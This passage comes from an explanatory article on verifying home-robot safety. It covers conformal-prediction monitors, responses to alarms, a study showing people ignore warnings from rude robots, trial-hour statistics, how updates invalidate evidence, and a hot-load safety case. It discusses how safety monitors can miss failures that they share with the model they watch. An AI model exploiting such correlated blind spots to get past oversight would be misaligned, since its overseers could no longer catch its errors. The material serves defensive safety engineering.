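Some monitors come with a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets its alarm threshold by applying a method called conformal prediction to a set of successful runs. If new runs resemble those, the method can limit false alarms to, say, 5% of successful runs. It gives no limit for missed failures, which matter more for a child's safety. Darwish and colleagues used a variant with no strict guarantee even for false alarms, and measured how often false alarms occurred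 instead.

The response to an alarm also has to be safe, so *RESCUE* (2026) proposes evaluating a monitor together with the action its alarms trigger. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that misread the situation after a collision and pulled over instead of staying still, dragging a pedestrian along the street. Cutting power to a robot holding a hot pan would be a similarly bad response.

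*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes limiting what a model can do with explicit rules, either inside the model or outside it. For example, a separate program could keep the gripper closed unless an approved surface is underneath. Such a rule is simple enough for model checking, but the robot still has to recognise the surface correctly.

### Whether people act on warnings

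A home robot's safety may depend on someone responding to it. In *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance published by the University of York, Menon points out that a robot may report that the oven is on but leave a person to switch it off. If the person finds the robot rude or annoying and ignores it, the oven stays on. Menon calls a robot's observance of social norms its "social credibility", and recommends that when this falls too low, the robot should drop or delay minor messages, such as offers of a drink, so that people still respond to the important ones.

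*How a Robot’s Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?* (Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, 2019) describes an experiment in a research house near the University of Hertfordshire. Thirty people did sudoku puzzles while a robot interrupted them with four warnings. For half of them, the robot was polite, kept a suitable distance and faced them when it spoke. For the others, it was abrupt, passed too close and looked at the floor.

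| Warning | Responded to the polite robot | Responded to the rude robot |
|---|---|---|
| Oven left on | 79% | 50% |
| Power sockets on, second warning | 71% | 31% |
| Another robot overheating | 79% | 56% |

The differences are large but uncertain. Holthaus and colleagues call the study preliminary and report no statistically significant results. The percentages don't fit two groups of 15, since half of 15 is not a whole number; groups of 14 and 16 would fit. Nobody in the study was looking after a child, and the researchers told everyone that responding was optional.

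The finding is still useful for designing trials. If the robot protects the child partly by calling the grandparent, the trial should record whether the grandparent comes, not just whether the robot called. The trial should also last long enough for the family to get tired of the robot. Making the robot polite would not solve the problem of false alarms, because a polite robot might get people to act on wrong warnings as well as correct ones.

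### How many hours without a failure?

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a gap between success on benchmarks and safety in real homes, which contain children, pets, hot surfaces and furniture that moves. Trials in homes can narrow that gap, but they take a great many hours.

Suppose failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that makes this chance 5%:

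e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n.

A company therefore needs about 30,000 hours without a failure to show that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 hours. A trial in 100 homes, at ten hours a day, would take 30 days. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the trial needs about 47,000 hours in total, with no second failure.

A robot that runs ten hours a day and fails once in 10,000 hours would fail about once every 2.7 years in each home. A family could accept that rate for dropped towels but not for spilled boiling water. Showing that the robot fails less than once per million hours, the limit for some emergency stops, would take 3 million hours without a failure, or more than eight years in the same 100 homes.

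Hours are also the wrong unit for hot loads, because the robot spends most of its time on other tasks. Suppose each robot puts down a hot load three times a day while a child is at home. In 30 days, 100 robots do this 9,000 times. If they never leave a hot load within the child's reach, the upper bound on the rate of this mistake is 3/9,000, or one in 3,000. If the company then sells 10,000 robots, they will put down 30,000 hot loads a day, and the trial result would be consistent with their leaving ten of those within a child's reach.

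The number of homes in a trial matters as well as the number of hours. If 2% of homes have a layout that the robot can't handle, a trial in 100 homes has a 13% chance of including none of them. A trial in 30 homes, the number Figure used for Helix 2.5, has a 55% chance. Running the trial for longer in the same homes would not change these chances.

A company also can't test a robot by having it carry boiling water around toddlers. The company could fill the mugs with lukewarm water, program the robot to treat them as hot, and keep an adult in the room. The adult may move a badly placed mug before anyone records the mistake, so the researchers would have to check the video for near misses. Tests in staged kitchens without children can provide far more repetitions. If 100 robots each put down 200 loads a day, they would reach 3 million loads in 150 days, though in much less varied surroundings.

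### What a software update does to the count

Incident-free hours are evidence only about the software that was running at the time. Fisher and colleagues note that after a change to a system, even the old tests may no longer be usable. With hand-written software, engineers can sometimes show that a change to one part, such as the code that tells jokes, cannot affect the gripper. This is much harder with a learned model, because the same parameters may control many tasks, and training the model to fold shirts could change where it puts pans. Unless the company can rule out such effects, it has to start counting hours again from zero.

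A company that updates its robots every two weeks could collect at most 14,000 hours on each version from 100 homes. To collect 30,000 hours before the next update, it would need at least 215 homes.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a company called RobotCorp, whose AI system has permission to merge changes. If RobotCorp replaces Gemini 2.5 with a newer version, the system loses that permission until the company revalidates it. A home robot could follow the same rule: after an update, it would still fold towels but would not carry hot loads until the new version had passed its tests.

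The company can keep some of its evidence valid after an update by putting the rule about hot loads in a small separate program that updates don't change. The hours recorded before the update still count as evidence for that program, provided the new model doesn't create situations that those hours didn't cover. A robot that used to carry one mug at a time and now carries a loaded tray would need new tests.

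### A safety case for hot loads

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim in a safety case name the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority and how much risk is acceptable. The word "never" has to go, because no finite trial can support it. A better claim would be:

With software version 4.2, in a home where an adult has approved the surfaces, the robot leaves a hot load where a child under six can reach it less than once in every million times it puts down a load.

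"Hot" would include anything from the hob, oven or kettle until the robot has measured that it is cool. "Within reach" would include anything a child can reach by standing on a chair. The table sets out the argument with invented evidence.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The robot recognises hot loads | Tests of its heat sensor on 500 containers | An insulated mug is cool on the outside |
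| The gripper opens only over an approved surface | Model checking of the separate program that controls it | The camera mistakes a low table for the worktop |
| The load stays out of reach | Trials in homes, with checks for chairs nearby | A child moves a chair after the robot has left |
| The rule survives remote control, new instructions and loss of power | Tests with operators, conflicting orders and power cuts | The robot falls while carrying the load |
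| Failures are rarer than one in a million | 3 million clean put-downs, mostly staged | Real kitchens vary more than staged ones |

Perception is the weakest part of this argument when the robot relies on a learned model. Model checking can prove that the gripper stays closed unless the robot has identified an approved surface, but it can't prove that the identification is right, because nobody has a formal definition of a low table or a child in terms of camera pixels. The manufacturer can only measure how often the model is wrong on a sample of images and hope that images from the family's kitchen resemble the sample.

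A monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the robot. Suppose the robot chooses a bad surface once in every 1,000 times it puts down a hot load, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those errors. If the two fail independently, a hot load ends up in a bad place once in 100,000 times. But if half of the robot's errors come from a misleading camera image that also fools the monitor, this happens about once in 2,000 times. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering this kind of dependence.

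A sensible safeguard would therefore use information that does not come from the camera, such as the height of the robot's hand, which the robot can calculate from the angles of its joints. A program that keeps the gripper closed below 85 cm would stop the robot from putting the object down on the floor or most coffee tables, however badly the model misread the picture. It would still let the robot use the front edge of the worktop, where a four-year-old can reach the handle, instead of the back.

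Until a manufacturer has evidence like this, the robot should refuse to carry hot loads, much as 1X blocks cooking on NEO. The manufacturer would still need to test the refusal, because a robot clearing the table has to detect which mugs are hot.
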